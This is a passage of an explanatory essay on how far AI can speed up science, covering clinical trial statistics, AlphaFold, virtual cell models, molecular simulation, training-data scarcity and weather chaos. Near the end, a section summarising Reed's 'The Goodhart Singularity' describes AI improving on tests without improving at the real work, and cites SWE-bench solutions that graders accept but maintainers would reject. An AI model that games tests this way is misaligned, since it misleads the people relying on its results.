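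Insilico's co-chief executive, Ren Feng, told City News Service that AI-developed drugs have not yet shown a higher clinical success rate, mainly because too few have finished late-stage trials. As of February 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved no AI-developed drugs, according to *AI in drug discovery* (Singh, 2026).

Some companies use AI to predict which trials will fail. BioinvestGPT, a start-up in Copenhagen, simulates trials on virtual patients. It gave Reuters its forecasts for several trials before the results were known, and five of the first six were right. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 11% of the time, so the record is encouraging but short. Dropping bad drugs early frees money and patients for better ones, but each of those still needs its own trials.

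### How more patients can save time

In many phase 3 trials, researchers count events such as heart attacks or deaths in a treated group and a comparison group. Chance alone makes the two counts differ, so they need enough events to detect a real difference. For two groups of equal size, a standard approximation is

events needed = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln HR)²

HR is the hazard ratio, the risk at any moment in the treated group divided by the risk in the other group, and ln is the natural logarithm. The 1.96 keeps the chance of finding an effect when the drug has none at 5%. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the assumed size.

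A drug that reduces risk by 25% has a hazard ratio of 0.75, so researchers need about 380 events. If 5% of participants, averaged over both groups, have an event each year, a trial with 2,000 participants takes about four years to reach 380 events, and one with 20,000 takes about four and a half months.

| Reduction in risk | Events needed | Wait with 2,000 people | Wait with 20,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
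| 10% | 2,800 | Impossible, with more events than people | 3 years |
| 25% | 380 | 4 years | 4.5 months |
| 50% | 65 | 8 months | 3 weeks |
| 75% | 16 | 2 months | 6 days |

These times leave out recruitment and assume that the drug works immediately. The formula is also only approximate for the strongest effects, because trials need so few events to detect them.

An estimate of a drug's effect is imprecise when it is based on too few events. A recent trial of nerandomilast, another drug for lung fibrosis, had 1,177 patients, of whom 196 were American. *Effect of Nerandomilast in US Patients with Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that the higher dose reduced the Americans' risk of a sudden worsening, a hospital stay for breathing problems or death by an estimated 40%, but the confidence interval ran from a 70% reduction to a 22% increase.

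Recruiting enough people for a trial can take longer than waiting for the events it measures. Insilico needed up to nine months to enrol 71 patients at 22 sites. At that rate per site, enrolling 20,000 people in nine months would take about 6,200 sites. AI can search medical records for suitable patients, but enough of them have to exist and agree to take part, and somebody has to examine them.

### What more patients cannot reveal

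Suppose a drug causes heart damage that first appears after five years. Watching 20,000 people for four and a half months adds up to 7,500 years of observation, the same as watching 1,500 people for five years. Only the smaller, longer trial could detect the damage. Similarly, bisphosphonates, the most common osteoporosis drugs, in rare cases lead to unusual fractures of the thigh bone, and the risk rises with years of use.

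Benefits can also take time to build up. In two trials with 1,066 patients, the lung-fibrosis drug nintedanib roughly halved the loss of lung capacity over 52 weeks, a difference of 94 millilitres in one trial and 125 in the other, according to *Disease Mechanisms and Therapeutic Advances in Idiopathic and Progressive Pulmonary Fibrosis*. If that benefit grew steadily, it would be only about 25 millilitres after 12 weeks. Halving the effect quadruples the number of patients needed, so a 12-week trial would need about 20,000 patients to give the same certainty. That is close to the number of Americans who develop the disease each year, which is about 23,000 at the rate that Ren and colleagues cite.

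Even a trial with 20,000 patients could mislead if it ended before the drug's effect changed direction, as happened with pamufetinib, a drug for a related group of lung diseases. *Pamufetinib (TAS-115) for chronic fibrosing interstitial lung diseases with a progressive phenotype* reports that in a phase 2b trial, patients on the higher dose lost less lung capacity than the control group until week 10. By week 26 they had lost more, an estimated 158 millilitres against 64. A ten-week trial would have made the drug look promising. Rentosertib's encouraging result came after 12 weeks, which is why its 52-week trial matters so much.

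### Would stronger drugs make trials short?

Amodei blames slow trials mainly on weak drugs. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he speculated that trials of better, AI-designed drugs might take one year.

The formula supports much of this argument. A trial of a drug that halves risk needs about a sixth as many events as a trial of one that reduces it by a quarter. With 2,000 participants, the wait falls from four years to eight months without any new kind of trial.

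Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* argues that Amodei confuses a drug's chance of success with the speed of its trial. Its main example is osteoporosis. Rats without ovaries lose bone much as women do after menopause, and tests in these rats predict a drug's effects so well that about 84% of phase 3 osteoporosis trials succeed. But because fractures are rare, these trials typically need 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and cost $500 million to $1 billion. Only two osteoporosis drug candidates remain in late-stage development.

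The osteoporosis example is good evidence that confidence in a drug doesn't shorten its trial. But Amodei's argument is about drugs with larger effects, and the high success rate of osteoporosis drugs doesn't mean that their effects are large. If 1% of 12,000 participants have a fracture each year, researchers would need about three years to detect a 25% reduction, but only six or seven months to detect a 50% reduction, plus the time the drug takes to strengthen bone.

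Better drugs can also make later trials harder. A trial comparing a drug that reduces risk by 60% with a placebo needs only about 37 events. If doctors already have a drug that halves the risk, they may consider a placebo unethical, so the new drug has to be tested against the old one. It reduces risk by only 20% relative to the old drug, and researchers would need about 630 events to show this. A slightly better successor to an excellent drug may therefore need a much longer trial than the first drug did.

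Testing long-term safety also takes a minimum amount of time. Under international guidelines, at least 100 people should have taken a drug for a year before it is approved, if it is meant to be taken for years. So Amodei's figure of one year is about as short as a trial of such a drug could be under current rules. Regulators could shorten the requirement to six months, but the drug would then be approved without data on its effects over the rest of the year.

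### Why the Covid vaccine trials were fast

Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine on 2 December. The companies' main trial began on 27 July with about 43,500 participants and produced its final efficacy result on 18 November, less than four months later. Of the 170 people who fell ill with Covid at least a week after their second dose, 162 had received the placebo and eight the vaccine, so the vaccine was about 95% effective.

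This speed was possible partly because Covid was spreading so widely that many people in the placebo group soon caught it, and symptoms appeared within days of infection. The vaccine was also so effective that a small number of cases was enough to show that it worked.

The rest came from money, organisation and earlier research. Scientists had studied related coronaviruses and the messenger-RNA method for years. Companies overlapped the trial phases instead of waiting between them, and volunteers signed up quickly. Regulators reviewed data as it came in. Governments ordered billions of dollars' worth of vaccines before anyone knew whether they worked, so several manufacturers could start production early.

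Governments and companies could copy the second set of conditions for other drugs if they were willing to pay, but they could not make lung fibrosis progress in days or make every new drug 95% effective. Even in the emergency, the FDA wanted at least half of the participants followed for two months after their last dose.

The COVID-19 vaccine trials missed two things. One was that the messenger-RNA vaccines occasionally cause inflammation of the heart, mostly in young men, which doctors discovered in 2021. A much larger trial could have found this sooner, since the inflammation usually appears within days of vaccination. The other was that protection against infection fades over several months, which people could learn only by waiting that long.

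### Early measurements in place of slow outcomes

Researchers can avoid some waiting by using a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement used in place of a later outcome, such as tumour size instead of survival. In the 1990s, for example, HIV researchers found that drugs which kept the amount of virus in the blood very low also prevented AIDS and death. Regulators could then accept blood tests after 24 or 48 weeks instead of waiting for patients to fall ill. This surrogate works well because the virus causes the disease and because earlier trials had measured both the virus and the illness.

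The heart drug pelacarsen recently failed in a trial. It lowers lipoprotein(a), a cholesterol-carrying particle in the blood that researchers had linked to heart disease, and a blood test can show this effect within weeks. In December 2019, Novartis began a trial with more than 8,000 patients to test whether lowering the particle prevents heart attacks and strokes. According to KSL, the company said in September 2026 that lowering it had not prevented them. BioinvestGPT's simulation had predicted success, its only wrong prediction in the six trials. The particle may matter less than researchers thought, or patients may need to lower it earlier in life. If regulators had approved pelacarsen based on the blood test, an ineffective drug would have reached the market almost seven years before the trial showed that it didn't work.

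Rentosertib's phase 3 trial also depends on a surrogate, since its main measure is lung capacity rather than survival. The evidence for this surrogate is mixed. *Efficacy and Safety of Inhaled Treprostinil in Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* combines two phase 3 trials in which another drug preserved lung capacity over 52 weeks and reduced clinical worsening, but the trials did not establish that patients lived longer.

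AI may be very good at finding new surrogates in old trial data, but researchers would have to check them against real outcomes, as with the DNA marks of ageing. Good surrogates also attract money. Asimov Press cites a 2015 study that compared blood cancers with solid tumours. The FDA accepted short-term surrogates in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers and about half of those for solid tumours, and blood cancers attracted 112% more private research funding.

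### How much of the time is physical

Rentosertib's schedule shows roughly how much of the waiting is unavoidable. The trials are expected to take about 79 months from the start of phase 2a to the end of phase 3. Treatment lasts 12 weeks per patient in the first trial and 52 weeks in the second, or about 15 months in total. If every other delay disappeared, the trials would be a little over five times faster. To speed them up further, researchers would have to shorten the treatment itself, which would be safe only with a very strong effect or a very good surrogate endpoint.

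The other 64 months have several causes. The speed of recruitment is partly limited by physical events, because patients must develop the disease and reach a hospital, but more sites and better ways of finding patients would speed it up. The 25 months between the trials had to cover work such as analysing the results, planning phase 3 and preparing the sites. Money and regulation affect how long such work takes, and AI could do much of the analysis and paperwork.

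Regulatory review takes 1.3 of the 10.5 years in BIO's figures, so immediate approval would make clinical development only about 1.14 times faster. But regulators also influence how long trials take by deciding which outcomes and how much follow-up they will accept.

Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis and a board member at Anthropic, expects a modest gain from AI. He said it could cut average drug development from 12 years to about eight within a decade, and he hoped it would raise the share of drugs that win approval from 8% to 12%, according to Hindustan Times' *Biology Is Outsmarting Investors Betting Billions on AI Drugs*. Development would then be 1.5 times as fast, and the same number of drugs entering trials would yield 1.5 times as many approved medicines.

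## Protein structures and living cells: what can be predicted from existing data

Clinical trials are slow partly because nobody can calculate what a drug will do in a patient. Biologists can now often calculate the answer to a much smaller problem, the shape of a protein. AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts in minutes shapes that used to take laboratories months or years to work out. Programs built to predict how a whole cell responds to a change have done much worse, even though some were trained on data from tens of millions of cells.

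### How AlphaFold used half a century of measurements

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds, and its folded shape largely determines what it does. To find the shape, researchers scatter X-rays off crystals of the protein, or freeze it and image it with an electron microscope. Since 1971 they have deposited the results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. By 2021 it held just over 180,000 structures, many of them from repeat studies of the same protein, according to *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database*. That paper counts more than 55,000 distinct proteins, while Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, count around 100,000. The counts presumably differ because the two papers use different criteria for treating similar proteins as distinct.

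AlphaFold learned from structures released up to April 2018. Its training took about 11 days, but filling the archive had taken 47 years.

The program also used the genes of related species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often comes with a compensating mutation in the other. So if positions 20 and 85 keep changing together across hundreds of species, they are probably neighbours, even if they are far apart on the chain. Each related sequence is in effect the result of a natural experiment, because it shows a set of changes that left the protein working. One of the collections AlphaFold searched held 2.2 billion sequences. Jumper and colleagues found that accuracy fell substantially when a protein had fewer than about 30 related sequences, and that having more than about 100 added little.

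In 2020, DeepMind entered AlphaFold in CASP, a contest in which teams predict protein structures that laboratories have solved but not yet published. AlphaFold's median error in placing the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best team's median error was 2.8 ångströms. The other teams could use the same public archive, so most of this threefold difference must have come from AlphaFold's design and the computing power behind it. This is good evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares's view that existing data can contain answers that nobody has yet extracted.

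The AlphaFold database now holds predicted structures for more than 214 million protein sequences (Varadi, Bertoni and colleagues, 2023, *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database in 2024*), about 2,000 times the number of proteins whose structures people had measured when AlphaFold appeared. But the predictions vary in quality. In the first set covering all human proteins, only 58% of the amino acids had confident predictions, according to *PYTHIA*. Some of the rest belong to flexible stretches that have no fixed shape to predict.

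AlphaFold is also weaker on proteins with few known relatives, and on proteins that get their shape mainly from the other proteins they attach to. It can miss the effect of a small change in the sequence, which matters because a single wrong amino acid can cause an inherited disease. *High-resolution protein modeling through Cryo-EM and AI*, a review from October 2025, still lists flexible regions, large complexes and new kinds of fold as significant limitations. In most of these cases, either the archive holds few comparable examples or the sequence alone doesn't determine the shape.

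### Predicting how a cell responds

To learn what a gene does, researchers often switch it off and see what changes in the cell. They can measure each gene's activity by counting the RNA copies the cell has made from it. A "virtual cell" would predict these changes on a computer, without the experiment. If it worked for many genes and cell types, drug developers could test thousands of targets this way and take only the best to the laboratory.

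*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested seven AI models on this task. Five were foundation models, which learn general patterns from data on millions of cells before being trained for a particular task. One test used an experiment that had increased the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes. The models were given the results for all the single genes and half of the pairs, and had to predict the results for the other half.

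The baseline was a rule that uses no AI and adds the effects of changing each gene alone, on a logarithmic scale. If turning up gene A doubles the activity of gene X, and turning up gene B also doubles it, the rule predicts that turning up both will quadruple it. All seven models made substantially larger errors than this rule.

The rule cannot predict an interaction, where two genes together do more or less than their separate effects suggest. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 interactions among 124,000 measurements, or about 4%. None of the models predicted these interactions better than a baseline that assumes nothing changes, although these are the cases where AI ought to be most useful.

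They then tested some of the models on the effects of switching off single genes that had not been switched off in the training data. None consistently beat a simple linear model, or even a prediction that always gave the average response in the training data. The best results came from a linear model trained on experiments that switched off genes in a different cell line. Training on large atlases of undisturbed cells helped only a little.

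Other groups found similar results. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) report in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* that a simple method from their team at Pfizer beat the best deep-learning models. *Systema* compared three well-known models with simple averages on ten datasets and found that the models and the averages performed about equally well.

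Part of the remaining disagreement is about how to score a prediction. A model that predicts the same average response whichever gene is switched off will be roughly right about most measurements, but it can't show how switching off gene A differs from switching off gene B. A model that departs from that average may tell the two apart and still make larger errors overall. *VCBench* (2026) lists 26 scores for the task. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review from April 2026, says that newer comparisons have found some scores on which foundation models do better, and describes the question as open.

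### The Virtual Cell Challenge

The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, has run a yearly contest since 2025 that it hopes will do for cells what CASP did for proteins. The institute made the second contest much harder than the first.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cells in the test | One line of human embryonic stem cells | Six lines from different tissues, three of them for the final ranking |
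| What entrants received | Responses to switching off 150 genes, with 150 more genes kept for testing | The undisturbed cells and a list of genes to switch off |
| Scores that decided the main prizes | Three | Six |
| Winner | BioMap Research | Illumina |

More than 1,200 teams submitted results to Arc Institute's Virtual Cell Challenge in 2025. According to the institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*, the models got better at telling genes apart and at finding which genes respond, but they did not consistently beat simple baselines. Almost all of them had a larger average error than the baseline. The winning team had noticed that AI alone didn't reliably beat statistics, so it gave its model simple facts such as how often each gene had changed in the training data. Turbine, a drug-discovery company, came 15th with a type of regression first described in 1970 (*How did we get a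 regression model to the top*, 2025).

Some teams also learned to exploit the scoring. One score measured how well a model's predictions for different genes could be told apart, and an entrant showed that exaggerating every predicted change raised that score. The scoring also did not penalize larger-than-average errors, so the best teams had little reason to reduce theirs.

Illumina, which makes DNA sequencing machines, won the second contest in November 2026 with a score of 0.4399, according to DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026). The article's headline says the top seven teams all used real experiments to find answers. Illumina credits a new algorithm and its Billion Cell Atlas, which records how cells from more than 200 lines respond to changes in their genes. First place shows that Illumina's predictions were better than those of the roughly 1,500 other competitors, but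 it doesn't establish that they are highly accurate, as the company claims. The score combines several measures, so it doesn't mean that the model got 44% of the responses right.

### Data, method or subject?

For cell models, the number of different experiments matters more than the number of cells measured, because a thousand cells with the same gene switched off mostly repeat one another. Arc Institute offered entrants in the 2025 contest measurements from over half a billion cells, but the contest's own dataset of about 300,000 cells covered only 300 different changes.

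People have about 20,000 genes that code for proteins, which make about 200 million pairs. Testing the effect of changing each pair in a thousand cells would take 200 billion cells, for only one cell type at one moment. Most of these tests are unnecessary because the adding rule works for most pairs, but it is hard to know in advance which pairs are exceptions.

The method used in today's cell models may also be at fault. By 2019, decades of work had produced no accurate general method for predicting protein structures, but in 2020 DeepMind produced one using the existing archive. The failure of today's cell models is similarly weak evidence that a better model would fail on the same data.

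Cells are also harder to predict. A protein's sequence usually leads to one stable shape, and researchers can judge a prediction by measuring how far its atoms are from their true positions. A cell's response to a change depends on the type of cell, its neighbours, its food and how much time has passed. The usual way of counting RNA destroys the cell, so researchers can't measure the same cell before and after the change.

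Of the three, missing data has the best evidence behind it. In the 2025 tests, data on undisturbed cells barely helped, but data from experiments that changed genes did, and the 2026 winner had an unusually large collection of such experiments. However, the organisations that argue this most strongly also produce or sell data. Tahoe Therapeutics, which calls data "the bottleneck", is working with Arc and Biohub, a research organisation in California, to measure more than 120 million cells. Biohub (2026) has committed $500 million over five years and says that accurate models of the cell will need orders of magnitude more data than exist. If that is right, a faster AI would have to wait for much of this measuring, although automated laboratories could shorten the wait.

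### What thinking cannot settle

Measurements of undisturbed cells may be of limited use for a more general reason. Suppose researchers have recorded whether two genes, A and B, are on or off in each of a million undisturbed cells. Both genes are on in 45% of the cells and both are off in another 45%. Only A is on in 5%, and only B is on in the remaining 5%.

One hypothesis is that gene A controls gene B. A is on half the time, and B matches it in 90% of cells. The other is that B controls A in the same way. Both predict exactly the percentages in the records, and they differ only in what happens when somebody switches A off. B will then be off in 90% of cells if A controls it, but still in half of them if B controls A.

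| What the researchers see | Probability if A controls B | Probability if B controls A | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed cell, both genes on | 0.45 | 0.45 | × 1 |
| Undisturbed cell, only A on | 0.05 | 0.05 | × 1 |
| A switched off, B is off | 0.9 | 0.5 | × 1.8 |
| A switched off, B is on | 0.1 | 0.5 | × 0.2 |

Under the rule of probability used for Mercury's orbit, each independent observation multiplies the odds between the hypotheses by the number in the last column. For an undisturbed cell that number is 1, so a researcher who starts undecided is still undecided after observing a million of them. If the researcher then switches off A in ten cells and finds B off in nine of them, the odds become 1.8⁹ × 0.2, or about 40 to 1 in favour of A controlling B. Twenty cells with the same proportions would make the odds almost 1,600 to 1.

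As with the rival theories of gravity, an overlooked record might distinguish between the two hypotheses, such as a patient born with a broken copy of gene A, or a film showing which gene turns on first. A fast AI can search for such records, and if it finds none, it can choose an experiment that needs only ten cells. The argument proves that some questions need new measurements, but it doesn't establish how many of the questions people care about do.

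### "That Alien Message"

In a 2008 story, Yudkowsky argues that people greatly underestimate what existing data can reveal. Its characters, a civilisation of very clever people, receive pictures from another universe and have years to think about each one. They work out much of that universe's physics from very few pictures. Yudkowsky also claims that an ideal reasoner watching webcam footage of a falling apple would, by the third frame, be considering general relativity as a hypothesis, though perhaps not as the most likely one.

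Simple arithmetic makes this more plausible. A yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number of hypotheses, so 30 answers can be enough to pick one out of a billion. A small webcam picture of 640 by 480 pixels, with 24 bits of colour per pixel, contains over 7 million bits. Many of these are redundant, but even a tiny fraction of them would be far more than a person uses.

The bits help only if the hypotheses predict different values for them. At 30 frames a second, an apple falls about two centimetres between the first frame and the third. Newton's and Einstein's theories give predictions for that fall that differ by roughly one part in a billion, a distance smaller than an atom and far too small for a webcam to detect. The reasoner could think of Einstein's theory, and might like it for its elegance, but the three frames couldn't show that it was better than Newton's.

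The story makes a good case that the amount of data is a poor guide to how much a better thinker could learn from it, and AlphaFold is a real example. But the story cannot establish whether a particular set of records contains the answer to a particular question, because Yudkowsky chose what the pictures would contain.

### Can simulation replace measurement?

If scientists know the laws that govern a system, they may be able to calculate a result instead of observing it. They have known the main equation for ordinary matter, Schrödinger's, since 1926. It describes how electrons behave and therefore, in principle, nearly all of chemistry, but it is hard to solve.

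Electrons repel one another, so where one is likely to be depends on where all the others are. A complete description therefore needs a number for every possible combination of positions. With 10 grid points in each of three directions, one electron has 1,000 possible positions and two electrons have a million combinations. In general,

numbers needed = 10^(3N)

where N is the number of electrons. A water molecule has ten electrons and needs 10³⁰ numbers. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the smallest unit of table salt, have 28 electrons and need 10⁸⁴, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A computer with a thousand times the memory could handle only one more electron.

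Chemists have much better descriptions than a simple grid, but in general every known exact method still needs exponentially more computation on ordinary computers as electrons are added. Quantum computers may one day avoid this for some problems. In practice, scientists use approximations, most often density functional theory. It replaces the combinations of positions with the density of electrons at each point in space, so the description no longer grows exponentially with the number of electrons, but scientists have to approximate how the electrons affect one another.

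The loss of accuracy is clear in calculations of the band gap, the energy an electron needs before it can carry current through a material. The band gap determines the colour of an LED and the light that a solar cell can absorb. The simplest version of density functional theory often gives less than half the true value. A more careful method called GW comes much closer, but in a 2006 comparison by the physicist Mark van Schilfgaarde and colleagues, its full version was still off by about 7% for calcium oxide, 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide.

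Greater accuracy also takes more computing time. With ten times as many electrons, a calculation typically takes about 1,000 times as long with the simple method and about 10,000 times as long with GW. If both methods took an hour for 100 electrons, the simple method would take six weeks for 1,000 electrons and GW about 14 months.

Neural networks have changed this trade-off by learning from many finished calculations to estimate the result for a new molecule, without repeating the full calculation. In 2025, Meta and its research partners released Open Molecules 2025, a collection of more than 100 million density functional calculations that had taken about six billion processor hours. Models trained on such data can give similar answers around 10,000 times faster, but they also reproduce the errors in those calculations. Microsoft's Skala, also from 2025, addresses this by learning a better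 approximation from slower, more accurate calculations on small molecules. Researchers have to check against measurements how well such corrections carry over to large or unusual materials.

AlphaFold shows that a shortcut can exist even where direct simulation fails. Jumper and colleagues give three reasons why simulating the physics had worked poorly for proteins: the calculations were too large, a protein's stability depends on its surroundings, and nobody could model the forces accurately enough. AlphaFold avoided most of these problems by learning from protein shapes that laboratories had already measured. The exponential growth therefore limits exact calculation, which is only one way to predict something. But the shortcut depended on measurements, so it replaced simulation more than it replaced experiment.

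Even a perfect simulation needs data about the particular object being simulated. Two blocks of silicon may contain different impurities, and two tumours may have different mutations, so someone has to measure the block or tumour first. In chaotic systems, even a very small measurement error eventually ruins the forecast.

An imperfect simulation can still save a great deal of laboratory work. Suppose 10 of 10,000 candidate materials are good, and a simulation wrongly rejects one of the good ones and wrongly keeps 1% of the bad ones. The laboratory then has to make and test about 109 materials instead of 10,000, and about one in 12 of them is good, compared with one in 1,000 before. It still has to test them because the simulation cannot show which nine are good.

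### Data for training AI itself

AI developers face their own shortage of data. Language models learn mainly from text on the internet, and developers' use of that text has grown much faster than people add to it. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the world had about 300 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of usable public text, and that developers would use all of it between 2026 and 2032. Chan and colleagues say the supply is on track to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. They add that people may struggle to write useful demonstrations for systems that outperform them.

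Developers have partly got round this by having models attempt a problem many times, checking the answers with a program, and training the models on the attempts that succeeded. This works well in mathematics and programming, where checking is quick. Chan and colleagues expect it to work for AI research too, since AI agents can test whether a change helps. They think progress in fields such as biology may depend on feedback that is slower, noisier or more expensive.

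Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that missing data is a much bigger obstacle than most people think. In his view, AI gets good at what it can practise, and for most valuable work AI companies have descriptions of the task but no record of anyone doing it. Programmers left behind their code, while negotiators and chief executives left memoirs and advice. Reed compares learning from these to training a chess program on commentary instead of games.

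Reed doubts that AI can overcome a lack of data by learning more from each example, because greater efficiency doesn't help when there are no relevant examples. He also doubts that developers can simulate the practice. To simulate a market, they would need to know what customers want, and often nobody knows that until customers have made their choices. An AI that improves itself inside a data centre would then get better at its tests without getting better at the work. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. The exaggerated predictions in the 2025 Virtual Cell Challenge were a small example. Reed gives another from SWE-bench, a programming test, where the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept.

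Synthetic data can do more than Reed's argument suggests, at least where some real data exist. DeepMind used AlphaFold to predict about 350,000 unsolved protein structures, kept the high-confidence predictions, and trained a new version on a mixture of these and the archive of real structures. The new version was considerably more accurate. But the first version had learned to make those predictions from real structures, so the method got more out of the real data but still depended on them.

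Tasks also rarely lack relevant data altogether. A negotiator uses language, arithmetic and knowledge of people, all of which AI can practise elsewhere. The main uncertainty in Reed's argument is how far skills carry over from one kind of work to another. He thinks they carry over poorly, and points to a company whose engineers spend about a week building a practice environment to fix each failure they find in a leading model. This is how developers worked in early 2026, and better training methods could change it.

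Another reply is that AI could learn on the job, as people do. Reed answers that researchers in an isolated data centre couldn't tell which learning method was best without a wide range of real problems to test the methods on. That seems too strong, because they could use unfamiliar games or scientific results kept out of the training data. Such tests might favour the wrong method, but they would give researchers some evidence.

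Reed's argument is about timing. He doesn't claim that superhuman AI is impossible, and he expects companies to get the missing data by putting AI to work throughout the economy. Some of the delay would come from customers who refuse to share their records, though they could change their minds at any time. The physical part of the delay is the time that results take to appear. An AI that writes advertisements can learn within a day which ones people click, and its copies can learn from thousands of campaigns at once, but an AI that plans new towns would have to wait years to see whether people liked living in them.

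## Weather forecasting and the limits of prediction in chaotic systems

Researchers can end a shortage of data about cells by measuring more of them, but extra measurements help much less in a chaotic system, because any remaining error in the starting state grows exponentially. Weather is the best-studied example. Meteorologists know the physics of air and water, measure the atmosphere around the clock and can check every forecast within days, but they cannot predict whether it will rain in London on a particular afternoon three weeks ahead.

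### How errors grow

Suppose a forecast starts with a small error δ that grows at a rate λ, so that after a time t it has become δe^(λt). The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches Δ, the largest error its users can tolerate. Solving for the time gives

t = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ)

If errors double every two days, their growth rate λ is about 0.35 per day. A starting temperature error of 0.1 °C then grows to 3.2 °C after five doublings, or ten days. If 3.2 °C is the largest error a forecaster can tolerate, measurements a thousand times more accurate would extend the forecast by only about 20 days, and another thousandfold improvement would add about 20 more.

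Thinking speed doesn't appear in the formula. A better thinker might work out a more accurate starting state from the same measurements, or correct faults in the equations. Both would help, but because of the logarithm, even a huge reduction in error would extend the useful forecast only modestly.

### Lorenz's argument for a fixed limit

In 1969 the American meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that the atmosphere is even harder to forecast than this, because errors in small features grow faster than errors in large ones. A mistake about one cloud soon becomes a mistake about the thunderstorm around it, and later about the whole weather front. Better measurements confine the starting errors to smaller features, but those errors grow faster, so each improvement extends the forecast by less than the one before.

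Suppose errors in features 1,000 km across take five days to ruin a forecast of the largest weather patterns. In a standard theory of turbulence, errors in 500 km features take 63% as long, or about 3.2 days, to spread to the 1,000 km features. Each further halving in size adds a step that takes 63% as long as the one before.

| Size of the features where errors start | How long the forecast lasts |
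|---|---|
| 1,000 km | 5 days |
| 500 km | 8.2 days |
| 250 km | 10.1 days |
| 1 km | 13.4 days |
| Infinitely small | 13.5 days |

The five-day starting value is assumed for illustration, but any other would also lead to a fixed limit. In this example, perfect knowledge of everything larger than a kilometre allows forecasts up to 13.4 days ahead, and also knowing nearly everything smaller adds only two hours.

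The usual two-week estimate is older than Lorenz's argument. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model. Critics have since noted that Lorenz's 1969 model leaves out processes that affect the exact limit, as Lorenz later accepted. Newer studies mostly put the limit somewhat later. More detailed simulations give about 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 within them, and averages over many forecasts retain some skill for about 23 days.

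Today's forecasts are useful for roughly ten days. One of the studies that Vonich and Hakim cite found that cutting the error in a forecast's starting conditions to a tenth would extend this to about 15 days outside the tropics. If that is right, even a superhuman forecaster with much better instruments could extend ordinary daily forecasts by less than a week.

### What learned weather models have changed

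Traditional forecasting programs divide the atmosphere into boxes and solve the equations of physics for each one on a supercomputer. Learned models instead use a neural network trained on about 40 years of "reanalysis", a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. The network learns to predict the state of the atmosphere 6 or 24 hours later, and it makes longer forecasts by using its own output as the next starting point.

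The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) put a machine-learned model called AIFS into regular service on 25 February 2025, alongside its physics-based system, the IFS. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that AIFS beats the IFS for the vast majority of variables and forecast lengths. ECMWF put the gains at up to 20% on some measures. In July 2025 it added an AIFS ensemble, a set of forecasts that shows the range of likely outcomes.

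The gains in speed and energy efficiency are much larger. AIFS produces a ten-day global forecast in minutes and uses about a thousandth of the energy of conventional systems, according to *Beyond Resolution* (2025). *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) cites speeds 10,000 to 100,000 times those of physics-based models. Forecasts therefore arrive earlier, and a weather service can run many more of them.

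Physics-based models still outperform learned models in some comparisons. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) compared the two ECMWF ensembles with wind measurements from more than 9,000 weather stations between July and November 2025. The physics-based ensemble was substantially better at every forecast length, but statistical corrections for each system's usual errors removed much of the difference. Other studies have found that physics-based models are better at forecasting record-breaking extremes, which are absent from learned models' training data.

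Over longer periods, learned models can fail in ways that have little to do with chaos. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran nine of these models for a simulated year and found three kinds of failure: values that grew uncontrollably, slow drift away from realistic weather, and loss of the seasonal cycle.

For decades, improvements to physics-based forecasting added about one day of useful range every ten years. Learned models surpassed much of that work within a few years, so the older methods had not made full use of existing data. But forecasts from Huawei's learned model, Pangu-Weather, are still useful for only about nine days. AI has so far made forecasts somewhat better and greatly reduced the computing power they need, but it has not extended their useful range by much.

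### The missing butterfly effect

In 2023 the meteorologists Tobias Selz and George Craig tested whether errors in Pangu-Weather grow in the way Lorenz described. They ran the model repeatedly from almost identical starting states, progressively shrinking the differences between those states. In physics-based models, the smallest differences grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two, so shrinking them further adds little to how far ahead the models can forecast. In Pangu-Weather, small differences grew no faster than large ones. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Selz and Craig found the same in other learned models in 2026.

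Chen and colleagues studied four newer ensemble models and also concluded that these models struggle to reproduce the fast early growth. Their evidence is limited because they used only one starting date and because, at a scale of about 400 km, three of the models began with differences already so large that no further growth was expected. Only NeuralGCM started with much smaller differences, and these did not grow as they should have.

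Hassanzadeh and colleagues think the missing growth and the good forecasts have the same cause. The training data are too coarse to show individual storms, so a learned model picks up their average effect on larger-scale weather without simulating them. It therefore avoids the errors that simulated storms would pass on.

They tested this on a toy atmosphere with eight slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained on only the slow variables, sampled at wide intervals, forecast them well but did not reproduce the fast error growth. The same kind of network trained on the complete data reproduced something like the fast growth, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

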